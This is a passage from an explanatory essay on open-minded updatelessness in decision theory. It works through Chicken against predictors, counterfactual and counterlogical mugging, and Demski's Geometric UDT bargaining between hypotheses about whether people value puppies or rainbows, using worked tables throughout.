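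Setting the file aside is also cruder than updatelessness requires. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, and seeing a dare after reading reports of 80 crazy predictors is a different situation from seeing one after reading reports of 2. Suppose Alice thinks she should have expected two kinds of road. Of every 26 roads, 25 are quiet, with 2 per cent of predictors crazy, and one is wild, with 80 per cent crazy. The overall proportion of crazy predictors is (25 × 0.02 + 0.8)/26 = 0.05, as before.

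A file on a hundred predictors leaves almost no doubt about which kind of road she is on. If a normal predictor foresees which file she will find and what she will do after reading it, her main policies score as follows:

| Response to a dare | Quiet road (25/26) | Wild road (1/26) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −0.2 | −8 | −0.5 |
| Always yield | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Yield only if the file shows a wild road | −0.2 | −1 | −0.23 |

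The last policy is the best. Under it, Alice does what she would do if she let the file set her prior, and she can find it without conditioning on the file. The same was true of the practice tosses in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's version of counterfactual mugging when Omega responded only to what the agent would do after those particular tosses.

A short file is more of a problem. Alice thinks of crazy predictors only if the file contains at least one. If the file covers five predictors, the proportion will then be at least 0.2, so she will swerve every time the hypothesis occurs to her. Even on quiet roads, about one five-predictor file in ten contains a crazy predictor. Under the two-road prior, one crazy predictor out of five should leave p at about 0.022, and she should dare. When a hypothesis comes to mind only because an instance of it has turned up, the raw proportion makes it look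 too common. The error is worse for shorter records, and a record of one crazy predictor and no others would put p at 1.

### Letting in the dare itself

Alice has also observed the dare she is now responding to. Suppose she revises p to 0.02 because of the long file, then conditions this revised prior on the dare. That leaves only courses of events in which the predictor dared her, and swerving is better in all of them. So she swerves, as she would for any other value of p. Here open-minded updatelessness collapses completely into ordinary updating, because Alice has the updating agent's prior, conditions it on the same observation, and makes the same choice for the same reason.

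A partial leak can be enough. If Alice's policy is to always dare, only crazy predictors dare against her, so conditioning on a dare would raise p to 1. Suppose that a share λ of this increase finds its way into her prior, which becomes

p′ = p + λ(1 − p).

If λ is 0, nothing has leaked, and if λ is 1, Alice is certain that the predictor is crazy, so she swerves. With a starting value of 0.02, p′ passes the threshold of 0.1 when λ is about 0.08, and with a starting value of 0.05, when λ is about 0.053. So Alice could take in a file on a hundred predictors and keep daring, but a twelfth of the effect of one dare would make her swerve.

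### Evidence that depends on the policy

The dare is much more dangerous than the file because normal predictors decide whether to dare Alice by predicting how she would respond. Her response to a dare therefore also affects the games in which she never sees one. The file's figures don't depend on her policy, and what she would do after reading one file doesn't affect how predictors treat her after she reads a different one.

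A file can lose this independence. Suppose normal predictors on quiet roads can swap the true file for a forgery that shows 80 crazy predictors, and do so whenever the forgery would make Alice yield. Crazy predictors don't forge the file. If Alice's policy is to yield only when the file shows a wild road, 98 per cent of predictors on a quiet road now forge the file and dare, so she yields and loses 1. The other 2 per cent crash into her, and she loses 10. Her average loss there rises from 0.2 to 1.18, and the policy's overall score falls to −1.17. Always daring still scores −0.5, because nobody gains by forging a file that she will ignore. The open-minded Alice should therefore dare whatever the file shows.

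If Alice lets this file inform her prior, she has trouble interpreting it, because the chance that it is genuine depends on her own disposition. If she is disposed to yield after reading about 80 crazy predictors, nearly all such files are forgeries, so the chance that she faces a crazy predictor is about 0.03 and daring looks better. But if she is disposed to dare, nobody forges the file. It is then genuine, the chance is 0.8, and yielding looks better. She avoids this circularity by comparing whole policies from time 0, since each policy has its own rate of forgery.

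Agents that one could call open-minded therefore differ in how much of what they have observed goes into the revised prior. An agent that includes everything, even the move it is responding to, is the updating agent. An agent can include a great deal and still act differently from the updating agent, provided that it leaves out observations to which others have tied their behaviour. Whether an agent has a principled reason to leave out some observations and not others is a separate question.

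The distinction also helps the librarian whom Omega asked for $100. People who describe problems about Omega often add that it has a long, well-documented history of predicting correctly. Demski thinks this detail does more than help the listener imagine the scene, and finds such problems most compelling when Omega has a record of making similar offers to people and being honest with them.

Suppose the open-minded librarian looks up a hundred strangers who told Omega's story to other people, and finds that 90 were swindlers and 10 were honest. She should refuse only if swindlers are more than 49.5 times as common as honest Omegas. Here they are 9 times as common, so she pays. If 99 had been swindlers, she would refuse. The record affects how much she trusts the offer, but it gives her no reason to discard the possibility of heads. If she also updated on the coin having landed tails, as an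 updating librarian does, she would refuse however many of the strangers had been honest.

### Changing the principles instead of the possibilities

An agent may also revise its prior without thinking of any new possibility, by reflecting on its principles for setting priors. The proposer who commented on Demski's essay confirmed that the original idea allowed for this, and added that it would let the agent adopt an objective prior if it came to believe there was one. Macé and colleagues had mentioned such reflection in 2023 but did not discuss it in detail. They were concerned that a young AGI's priors might be arbitrary, or might rest on principles it would reject if it thought about them.

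Reflection alone can change what Alice does, even if she observes nothing new. Suppose she has always known that predictors come in twenty temperaments, only one of which makes them dare regardless. At first she divides her probability equally between the two types, normal and crazy, so p is 1/2 and she yields. Then she decides it makes more sense to divide it equally among the twenty temperaments. This lowers p to 0.05, and she dares.

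But Alice may instead have given up the old principle because it would have led her to expect 50 crazy predictors in the file, and there were only 2. In that case the file changed her prior by changing the principle behind it. An agent could forbid itself to use any observation in setting its prior and still let observations affect the prior in this way.

Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the proposers thank for comments on their post, has written an essay about concepts that AI systems may need to get right before they make irreversible decisions. These concepts affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but no test clearly shows who is right about them. In the essay, two copies of an AI discuss their principles for forming beliefs. One says it trusts its principles because they work. The other objects that such principles define what counts as "working". The first replies that its practices have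 produced accurate forecasts before, and that it accepts a principle of relying on them in unfamiliar situations. The other asks why it accepts that principle.

The exchange counts against making principles purely a matter of evidence, since an agent needs some principle to determine what its evidence supports. But the agent may still be unable to keep evidence out of its principles. DiGiovanni also considers deriving priors by treating the most fundamental things in the world evenhandedly. To apply that principle, an agent has to know what those things are, and DiGiovanni thinks progress in physics could narrow down the answers. A laboratory result could therefore change the agent's prior even if the principle stayed the same.

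A leak from the laboratory would not harm Alice, because the result of the experiment does not depend on how she drives. The danger is that somebody will change her principles to change her behaviour. A normal predictor might send her a persuasive essay arguing for dividing probability equally between the two types. If it convinces her, p goes back up to 1/2 and the predictor can safely dare.

A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that an agent can tell safe updates from unsafe ones in advance, and raised this kind of worry about principles too. What an agent endorses on reflection is "just one more part of reality", so others can punish the agent for changing its mind about that as well. Alice has some protection if only normal predictors send essays, because she can then plan to dare after receiving one, as she did with the warnings, and never crash as a result. She loses this protection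 if she can't tell where an argument came from.

DiGiovanni leaves open which kinds of reflection count as progress, manipulation or arbitrary drift, and suggests that specifying open-minded updatelessness well is closely related to settling what makes a philosophical view correct. Following a suggestion from Clifton, DiGiovanni also proposes a broader version, "really open-minded updatelessness", in which an agent accepts any refinement that a maximally wise variant of itself would endorse, even one unrelated to priors.

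An agent that defines "maximally wise" too narrowly can commit itself to principles it later rejects. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that commits itself to doing what a maximally wise version of itself at time 0 would have wanted. The AI defines that version as having its present hypotheses, its present principles for setting priors and its present view of what exists. If the AI later rejects Bayesian reasoning and stops thinking in terms of priors, its commitment will still bind it to that way of reasoning.

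Defining ideal reflection too generously causes the opposite problem. DiGiovanni asks what an agent with limited powers should aim for if ideal reflection means reflecting with full information. A fully informed Alice would know which type of predictor she was facing and would advise swerving if it was crazy, but the actual Alice sees only that it has dared. If she infers from the dare that it is crazy and follows the advice, she will swerve after every dare. Normal predictors will foresee this and dare too, just as they do against an updating agent. So the wise variant can have better principles than Alice, but it must not know what the predictor did.

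## A bet on a digit of pi

An agent that wants wiser principles but no knowledge of the result must separate what it has reasoned out from what it has observed. This is easy when the result is how a coin landed, but a mathematical result is harder to classify because the agent can either read it off a calculator or work it out in its head.

Suppose Omega visits the librarian again and offers her the coin bet with a distant binary digit of pi in place of the coin. The digit is 1, so Omega asks her for $100. Had it been 0, Omega would have given her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay after seeing a proof that the digit was 1. She first thinks of this digit when she reads about it on a sheet of paper that also contains a proof of its value, and she checks the proof line by line.

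*Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this kind of bet counterlogical mugging and describes how thinking about it led to doubts that full updatelessness is achievable. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks readers who would happily keep paying every week over a single coin toss whether, when the bet is on a digit of pi, the digit's other value still feels "just as real" as time passes.

The librarian sets aside Omega's word that the digit is 1, since that is plainly an observation. Her choice then depends on what she does with the proof:

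| She treats the proof as | Prior probability of 0 | Score for paying | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| an observation | 1/2 | 4,950 | pays |
| help in setting her prior | 0 | −100 | refuses |

If the proof shapes the open-minded agent's prior, she refuses to pay, as an updating agent would, so open-mindedness collapses into updating here. A slight doubt about the proof would not change this, because she pays only if her prior for 0 is above 1/101, and a careful proof is wrong far less often than that. If she had only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, she could base her prior on its result and still pay, because the expected value of paying would be 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 910.

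### Is a proof an observation?

One reason to say yes is that the proof changes her probabilities just as conditioning would. Hearing about the digit gives her two new hypotheses. The proof adds no more hypotheses. It eliminates one of the two and doubles the probability of the other.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* offers another reason. In its example, an AI has to write a program to face this bet. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to deciding whether to accept a gamble that wins $10,000 on one value of the digit and loses $100 on the other. If the AI thinks the two values are equally likely, it accepts the gamble and writes a program that pays even when it has a proof of the digit's value. An agent that always does what it would have planned to do has to pay as well. The post calls this conclusion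 "pretty startling", since the agent would be making sacrifices for worlds it knows are as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

The case for letting the proof into the prior comes from the laws of probability. A commenter on the post pointed out that if a consistent prior gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1, and they imply that the digit is 1, then it must also give "the digit is 1" probability 1. On this view, one half was a mistake, and an open-minded agent corrects mistakes in its prior. Another commenter replied that one half is consistent with what the agent knew at the time, just as early physicists broke no law of probability by believing Newton.

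The 2023 definition doesn't settle the matter. It refers to the prior that the librarian now thinks she should have assigned at time 0. She now has the proof, but at time 0 she could not have known the digit without a long calculation.

In a comment on a related problem, Clifton was sympathetic to the idea that an agent should act on its best estimate of what an ideal agent would expect. This helps only if we know what the ideal agent can calculate. If it knows all of mathematics, its prior gives 0 no chance, and the librarian should refuse once she has seen the proof. If it can calculate no more than she could at time 0, its prior gives 0 a chance of one half, and she should pay. Clifton thought it "very unclear" how to form beliefs about such an agent.

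### What Omega has to predict

Using a digit of pi also makes Omega's task harder. If the digit had been 0, Omega would have had to work out what the librarian would do after checking a proof that it was 1. Any such proof would be invalid, and she would have found the error when she checked it. One commenter concluded that the question of what she would have done has no answer.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) describes an early version of the bet, using the 10,000th decimal digit, in which Omega alters the agent's reasoning instead. Omega replaces the result of the step in her mind that computes the digit with the other value, leaves the rest alone and sees whether she pays. The post uses this to argue against the intuition that a mathematical truth, unlike a coin toss, could not have turned out differently.

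A commenter asked whether one should also pay if the bet were about whether 0 is odd. Someone replied that this fact affects far more of what the agent knows, so the alteration would be much harder to make. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if a mathematical truth were false. But there is an objective answer to what the librarian would do if someone *told* her it was false, because Omega can run her mind on that message. So if Omega only tells her the digit, the bet is as well defined as the coin version. If she checks a proof, someone has to specify how Omega handles the impossible case.

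The 2009 post also compares the digit's position to the coin, which suggests a version that avoids both difficulties. Suppose Omega picked the position at random from a long stretch of pi in which half the digits are 1s. Even if the librarian had known all those digits at time 0, she would have assigned a 1/2 chance to Omega picking a 0. She therefore pays whether or not proofs shape her prior. Omega can also predict her by considering what she would do if it had picked a position that really holds a 1. How she classifies the proof matters only if the position was fixed from the start.

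### Updating on calculations only

Macé and colleagues say they do not address in detail how to set logical priors or "whether and how to update on logical evidence". This omission is relevant to Kokotajlo's complaint that agents can race over their reasoning too.

One of the proposers asked whether Kokotajlo had in mind a case very like the librarian's, in which an agent becomes aware of a proposition and learns a proof of it at the same moment. An open-minded agent would use the probability it would have given the proposition at the start, but the proposer admitted that "we don't know how to assign logical priors". The proposer added that this is a problem for every decision theory that relies on such priors.

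That is true, but open-minded agents have an extra difficulty. An ordinary updateless agent that has always been aware of the digit already has a probability for it, good or bad, and can keep that probability when the proof arrives. The librarian has to come up with a probability after reading the proof, so she must decide whether to use the proof in doing so.

In a discussion with Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, a commenter proposed that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Under this rule, the librarian pays for the coin but refuses the bet on the digit once she has checked the proof. The commenter argued that such an agent would never have an incentive to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races would end reasonably, and that it could still cooperate in the prediction problems common in the real world. The commenter expected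 bets on digits of pi to be rare and was willing to lose out on them.

Soto replied that equivalent situations could come up in bargaining. In Chicken, suppose Alice's prior for crazy predictors is 0.05, and she deduces the predictor's move before she can see it. If she concludes that it will dare, then under the commenter's rule she updates on this and swerves. A normal predictor that foresees this will dare. If she had seen the dare instead, she would have dared too, as in the original game, so the rule leaves her vulnerable only when she deduces the threat.

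The commenter accepted such losses, and suggested that an agent could sometimes avoid them by committing in advance, for instance by building another agent. Soto objected that the first agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything, and might choose badly. Soto's example is a frightened agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds and has little idea what it would miss by committing to aggression. An agent that ignores its calculations altogether always has this problem.

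### Quine's argument

Soto also denied that there is a sharp line between computational and empirical information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. Philosophers have traditionally separated analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which hold because of what the words mean, from synthetic truths, such as "it rained on Tuesday", which depend on how the world is. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that attempts to explain this distinction are circular. We call the sentence about bachelors analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" have the same meaning, but explaining sameness of meaning relies on the notion of analytic truth again. Quine also argued that experience never tests a single belief in isolation. When a prediction fails, we can give up any of the beliefs that led to it, even a law of logic, as some people have proposed doing to simplify quantum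 mechanics. For Quine, our beliefs form a web, with reports of experience at the edge and mathematics near the middle. We are much more reluctant to revise mathematics, but the difference is one of degree.

Quine's argument is about kinds of truth, so it doesn't refute the commenter's rule, which can sort information by how it reached the agent. The commenter replied to Soto that, given a prior over universes and an observation channel, one can define an agent that is updateless with respect to that prior but updates on any calculation it performs internally. Such an agent never has to decide whether a truth is analytic. If a calculator displays the digit, the digit counts as an observation because it came through the channel, even though it is a mathematical fact. Soto had already allowed that the philosophical problem might not be a practical one, and was more worried that other agents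 would not follow the same rule.

But the rule has odd results for the librarian. She pays if she takes Omega's word for the digit, then refuses if she goes on to check the proof, even though she was already convinced of its conclusion. It is also hard to say where her observation channel ends. If she works through the proof with pencil and paper, each intermediate result reaches her through her eyes. A designer could label a machine's inputs, but would have to decide whether to include notes the machine wrote to itself and later reread.

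Another commenter thought Quine had overlooked a different line. Many possible worlds are consistent, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would need observations to find out which one it was in. A question about pi has only one possible answer, and an agent can be unsure of it only because its computing power is limited. If the librarian sorted information this way, the digit would count as a matter of calculation however she learned it:

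| How she learns the digit | Sorting by channel | Sorting by what unlimited computing could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Omega tells her | pays | refuses |
| A calculator displays it | pays | refuses |
| She checks a proof in her head | refuses | refuses |

Both lines are fairly clear in these cases, but they differ on the first two ways of learning the digit. So even if Quine's argument fails here, the librarian still has to choose between the two lines.

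A blurred line can still mark a real difference, as between day and night. But a law that requires headlights after dark has to specify a time, or drivers at dusk won't know whether it applies to them. Similarly, the librarian can use the instruction to ignore observations and keep the results of reasoning to decide about the coin, but not about the digit, where she has $100 or $10,000 at stake.

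To decide her case, a rule would have to specify whether it classifies information by how it is acquired or by what it is about. If it classifies by how information is acquired, it would also have to specify which category reading a proof belongs to.

The rule would also have to specify how much calculation the librarian is assumed to have done at time 0. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* observed that an agent would not have committed to paying if the "coin" were as simple as whether 1 equals 1, since it would have worked out the answer in advance. If the librarian is assumed to have done an hour's calculation, she should refuse a bet on any digit she could have reached in that hour, but may still pay for one much further along.

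Finally, she needs a principle for assigning probabilities to anything beyond that limit. One half seems natural for a distant binary digit of pi, but the proposers were not sure that reasonable principles exist for mathematical questions in general.

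## An AI unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows

An agent that has to choose its prior late, as the librarian did for the digit of pi, may not know which prior is right. In 2024 Demski argued that such an agent should keep learning which is right, but gave no definite method. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, proposes one that combines updateless decision theory with a standard solution to bargaining problems. Demski offers it as an explicit model of some ideas in the 2023 proposal.

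The AI in this example does not know what people value. If human values are too complicated to write down, the AI will have to learn them from what it observes, even if only by asking people and believing their answers. It is not obvious that an updateless AI can do this. Demski treats "people value puppies" as one more proposition about the world, so uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about the correct prior. Macé and colleagues had left open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. The AI in the example has thought of every hypothesis from the start, but an open-minded agent that thought of one later and arrived at the same prior would face the same calculation.

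### Two versions of the example

Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, and the AI's prior gives each possibility a probability of one half. In rainbow-world, where people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe full of puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, rainbows are worth nothing and a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to produce. The AI can identify its world within three seconds of starting up.

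Always making rainbows has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while making whatever people value has one of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. The updateless AI therefore finds out what people value and makes it, just as an updating AI would. The two have to agree because, in this plain version, what the AI does in one branch doesn't affect the payoff in the other.

In the other version, each hypothesis about values covers both worlds. If people value rainbows, they value them just as much in the puppy-world that might have been. Always making rainbows is now worth 100 + 100 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100.

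| Policy | Plain version | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people do not value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |

So the updateless AI makes rainbows everywhere. If people value puppies, it will know this after three seconds and fill their universe with rainbows anyway. An updating AI would rule out the rainbow hypothesis and make puppies. The cross-branch dependence in this example comes from the values themselves, not from one agent predicting another.

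Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors", a name coined by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. If each hypothesis gave the other world a fraction k of the weight it gave its own, making rainbows in puppy-world would lose 0.5 × 90 = 45 and gain 0.5 × 100k, so the AI would do it only if k were above 0.9. But if a universe of rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, any k above 0.09 would be enough.

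Demski argues that what is good in one world can depend on what happens in another, because a world can contain facts about what would have happened elsewhere. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Anyone who cares about what happens in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, as mathematics and not just on particular screens, already has nosy values. The dependence can also arise through beliefs. For example, Omega might simulate rainbow-world from within puppy-world and create or destroy puppies depending on what it finds.

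One could give every nosy hypothesis zero probability, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. A commenter suggested telling the AI to match the pattern of values it observes locally, instead of maximising that pattern everywhere. This would bring back the plain version, but the AI would ignore anything people care about beyond their own world.

### The updating agent as a fallback

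Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties negotiating over the AI's policy. The Nash bargaining solution starts from what each party would get if the talks failed, and picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over that fallback. If two partners would earn 10 and 20 separately, but could earn 50 together and split it freely, the product is largest when each gains 10, so they take 20 and 30.

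Let a policy's score on a hypothesis be its expected value if that hypothesis is true. The fallback, π_b, is the policy an updating agent would follow. The AI chooses the policy π that maximises

Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)],

where Π means that the bracketed gains, one for each hypothesis Hᵢ, are multiplied together. Demski says the choice of Nash's solution was mostly habit. The choice of fallback matters more, because it is meant to ensure that no hypothesis scores lower than it would have if people had built an updating AI.

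A commenter pointed out that the formula can give a high score to a policy that loses on both hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the plain version, the updating policy scores 100 on the rainbow hypothesis and 90 on the puppy hypothesis. Making what people do not value scores 0 on both, so its "gains" over the updating policy are −100 and −90. Their product is 9,000, the highest of any policy, so the formula taken literally selects the worst policy available. The commenter thought one could easily assume the problem away, as bargaining theory normally does, by considering only agreements that leave nobody below the fallback. With that condition added, the AI makes what people value.

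*Geometric UDT* doesn't work out the bargain for the nosy version, but the calculation is short. Suppose the AI fills R of the two worlds with rainbows, where R can be any number from 0 to 2, and fills the rest with puppies. The rainbow hypothesis then scores 100R and the puppy hypothesis scores 90(2 − R). The updating policy has R = 1, with scores of 100 and 90. Any higher R lowers the puppy score and any lower R lowers the rainbow score, so R = 1 is the only choice under which neither hypothesis does worse than it does under updating.

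Making rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world also gives R = 1, so under this rule it ties with making what people value. If the AI breaks ties in favor of the fallback, or if the other world has even slightly less weight under each hypothesis than that hypothesis's own world, the AI does exactly what an updating AI would do.

The bargaining AI does not have an updating AI's beliefs, however. Demski notes that the policy chosen by bargaining also maximises expected utility on some prior, which the essay calls the "fair" prior, as opposed to the AI's "honest" one. In the nosy version, the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19, or about 0.474, instead of 0.5. With that prior, all four policies in the table score about 94.7, so making what people value does as well as the other three. An updating AI that had met puppy-lovers would give the rainbow hypothesis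 a probability of zero, while the bargaining AI still gives it 9/19, whatever the AI observes.

A policy fixed in advance can look much like learning. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this for two parties with different beliefs and aims who build a machine together. If a policy can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off, it must give more and more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict the machine's inputs. Suppose the parties start with equal weight, and one gave the first input a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2. After that input, the machine weights their interests four to one. The algebra resembles conditioning, but Critch stresses that the meaning is different. The machine is settling a bet between the parties and need not have a view about which is right.

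In the plain version, the rainbow hypothesis loses all its weight in this way once the AI meets people who love puppies. In Critch's model, each party's utility depends only on what actually happens, but the utility of a nosy hypothesis still depends on what happens in a world it predicted would not occur.

### When trade is possible

In the nosy version, there are no gains from trade between the two hypotheses, because making a world's worth of rainbows always means giving up a world's worth of puppies. Suppose instead that each world is three times as good at making the other's product, with both hypotheses fully nosy. Rainbow-world can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 300, and puppy-world can make puppies worth 100 or rainbows worth 300.

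| Policy | Rainbow score | Puppy score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Make what people do not value | 300 | 300 | 40,000 |
| Always make rainbows | 400 | 0 | ruled out |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 400 | ruled out |

The AI now makes whichever of puppies or rainbows people do not value, and making a mix of the two in either world would lower the product of the hypotheses' gains. It therefore departs from updating, and both hypotheses score three times as high as with an updating AI. Trade is still worthwhile if, for each hypothesis, value in the other world counts only half as much as value in its own, since the 300 is then worth 150.

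The people who live with the result may not see it that way. If they value rainbows, they will be in a universe of puppies, and the rainbows that compensate them will be in a world that doesn't exist. The librarian who pays Omega is in a similar position.

### Where one hypothesis ends and the next begins

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a single hypothesis, and in the one-off coin bet this determines whether the librarian pays. Her fallback is to refuse, which yields $0 however the coin lands. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails, so the condition that she may not lose under any hypothesis rules it out. If "the coin is fair and Omega is honest" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it, so she pays. If honest Omegas and swindlers were separate hypotheses, she would refuse again, however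 rare the swindlers were.

Chicken works the same way. Suppose one predictor in twenty is crazy. If normal and crazy predictors are separate hypotheses, the updating policy scores −1 on each, while always daring scores 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy one. Alice can't accept the −10, so she yields, and she would yield if the probability p of a crazy predictor were anything above zero. If "one predictor in twenty is crazy" is a single hypothesis, always daring scores −0.5 and the updating policy scores −1, so she dares.

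Demski offers a variant that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, and says this makes the result depend less on how one divides up the prior. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain part of the reason in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which applies the same formula to uncertainty between moral theories. If someone splits a theory with gain x into two identical copies with probabilities a and b, the copies contribute xᵃ × xᵇ, which equals the xᵃ⁺ᵇ that the undivided theory would contribute. But heads and tails are not copies of each other, because paying helps on one and hurts on the other, and a policy that causes a loss is excluded whatever power the formula applies.

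(The commenter who noticed the problem with negative gains also worried that these powers would favor improbable hypotheses when gains are smaller than 1. They do not. Measuring in cents instead of dollars multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so it can't change which policy wins.)

The idea of bargaining between hypotheses goes back to suggestions by Diffractor and Scott Garrabrant, which Demski described in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. A footnote there works through an example in which the agent starts with $500 and Omega makes the coin-bet offer five times. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails:

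| Times it agrees | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. The arithmetic is right, though paying three times would be only slightly worse. If the agent could agree to a fraction of an offer, it would stop at 2.475 offers.

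This result depends on a fallback of $0, which treats the agent as having nothing on either heads or tails if agreement fails. Demski assumes this and calls the analysis a toy. The 2025 rule instead sets the fallback at what an updating agent would have, which is $500 because it would refuse every offer. Under that rule, the agent no longer compromises by paying twice. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, it never pays, because even one payment would put tails below its fallback. If one hypothesis covers both results, it pays all five times, because each payment adds an expected $4,950.

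Demski had also recognised that a single coin bet gives the hypotheses nothing to bargain over, because the heads hypothesis can't give the tails hypothesis anything in return for paying, and imagined the payment as part of a larger deal. For such a deal, suppose two Omegas bet on the same toss. One rewards the librarian on heads and asks for $100 on tails, and the other does the reverse. She refuses both bets if she bargains over each separately, but if she bargains over them together, she pays whichever Omega asks, because agreeing to both leaves her $9,900 better off however the coin lands.

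Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same sensitivity in moral decisions. Their character Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between a moral theory on which the donation matters more and one on which the killing does. Under bargaining, she should toss a coin for each choice if she takes them one at a time. If she takes them together, she should usually let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a problem because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once.

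### Was making rainbows a mistake?

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that the nosy version needs no remedy. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI has no reason to find out and should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources. The commenter suspected that the example seems wrong only because real people also want the AI to follow a good process for settling what they value.

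Demski replied that "50 per cent rainbows, 50 per cent puppies" can mean two things. It may describe what we want, in which case the AI should make rainbows. Or it may describe our uncertainty about true values that we can't yet articulate. We would then want the AI to serve whichever values are the true ones, and the bargaining rule comes close to that if value learning works well. The commenter asked whether rainbows become the right choice again once we add that both hypotheses are nosy. Demski answered that the commenter was insisting on maximising expected utility by an explicit model, even when another option, Geometric UDT, is provably better by our true values, whatever they are.

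The rule guarantees that people do at least as well as they would with an updating AI, whatever they value, but it does not guarantee that they do better than with an ordinary updateless AI, which would make rainbows everywhere. If people value puppies, the bargaining policy scores 90 and making rainbows everywhere scores 0, but if they value rainbows, the scores are 100 and 200. On the honest prior, the bargaining policy has the lower expected score, 95 compared with 100.

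Demski can still say that it is worth giving up those 5 points to avoid what an earlier draft of the reply calls an avoidable catastrophe, a universe with nothing in it that people value. This amounts to being risk-averse about values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising Σ pᵢ log(gainᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of each hypothesis. Because of the logarithm, a given improvement counts for more where the gain so far is small. They doubt that this is the right kind of caution. A donor torn between two causes might like being told to split the money, but under the formula it is just as good to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to one of them. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of maximising expected value across moral theories.

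### Hypotheses that block every bargain

Demski's essay itself raises another difficulty. Suppose two of the hypotheses are exact opposites, so that whatever is good on one is equally bad on the other. No policy can improve both scores, so at least one gain is always zero or negative, and the product can never rise above zero, its value at the fallback. A commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair therefore prevents any policy from scoring above the fallback, even when ignoring the pair would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski confirmed that it does, and thought the rule could probably be improved.

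A single hypothesis can stop the rule from preferring the rainbow-and-puppy trade to the fallback. This happens if we add to the 300-for-100 example a third world where people value kittens, but only those in their own world. An updating AI that met these people would fill the universe with kittens, so the kitten hypothesis already has its highest possible score at the fallback, and no trade can raise it. The product for the rainbow-and-puppy trade therefore falls from 40,000 to 200 × 200 × 0 = 0, which is no higher than the fallback's.

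A simple repair is to leave out of the product any hypothesis that can't gain, while still forbidding the AI to make it worse off. The AI could then make the trade despite the kittens, or despite an opposed pair that the trade doesn't affect. The repair would not help in Demski's extreme case, where the list of hypotheses is so broad that every set of values on it has an exact opposite. Any departure from the fallback then harms at least one of them, so the AI updates. Demski expects such lists to be common with machine-learning methods, and suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes what people really value.

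In 2024 Demski wondered whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring the lizards in Lizard World, who reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's, on the grounds that they demand too much. It can't when the fallback is the updating policy. That policy earns the full reward in Lizard World, and any departure from updating loses it, so the agent must refuse Omega on Earth, however unlikely the lizards are and however little they offer. Bargaining does protect Earth from lizards who reward other behavior. If they rewarded people for burning money on Earth, an ordinary updateless agent might burn it, but the bargaining agent would refuse because burning it would make the outcome under the Earth hypothesis worse than the fallback.

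When an open-minded agent thinks of a new hypothesis and adds it as a separate party to the bargain, the rule may permit fewer policies than before, but it won't permit any new ones as long as the other fallback scores stay the same. An agent that adds every new hypothesis this way will therefore never gain new ways to depart from updating, and may lose some it had.

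## Whether the line between new hypotheses and new evidence is ad hoc

The AI that has to choose between puppies and rainbows completes a set of six cases. Leaving the bargaining rule aside, the open-minded and updating agents compare like this:

| Case | They act alike if | They act differently if | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | crazy predictors have a prior above 1/10 | the prior is below 1/10 | the revised prior |
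| Coin bet | heads has a prior below 1/101 | the prior is above 1/101 | the revised prior |
| Catch-all | the crazy type takes more than about 0.057 of the 0.2 | it takes less | how Alice divides the catch-all |
| File on past predictors | what Alice has seen lifts her prior above 1/10 | her prior stays below 1/10 | which observations reach the prior |
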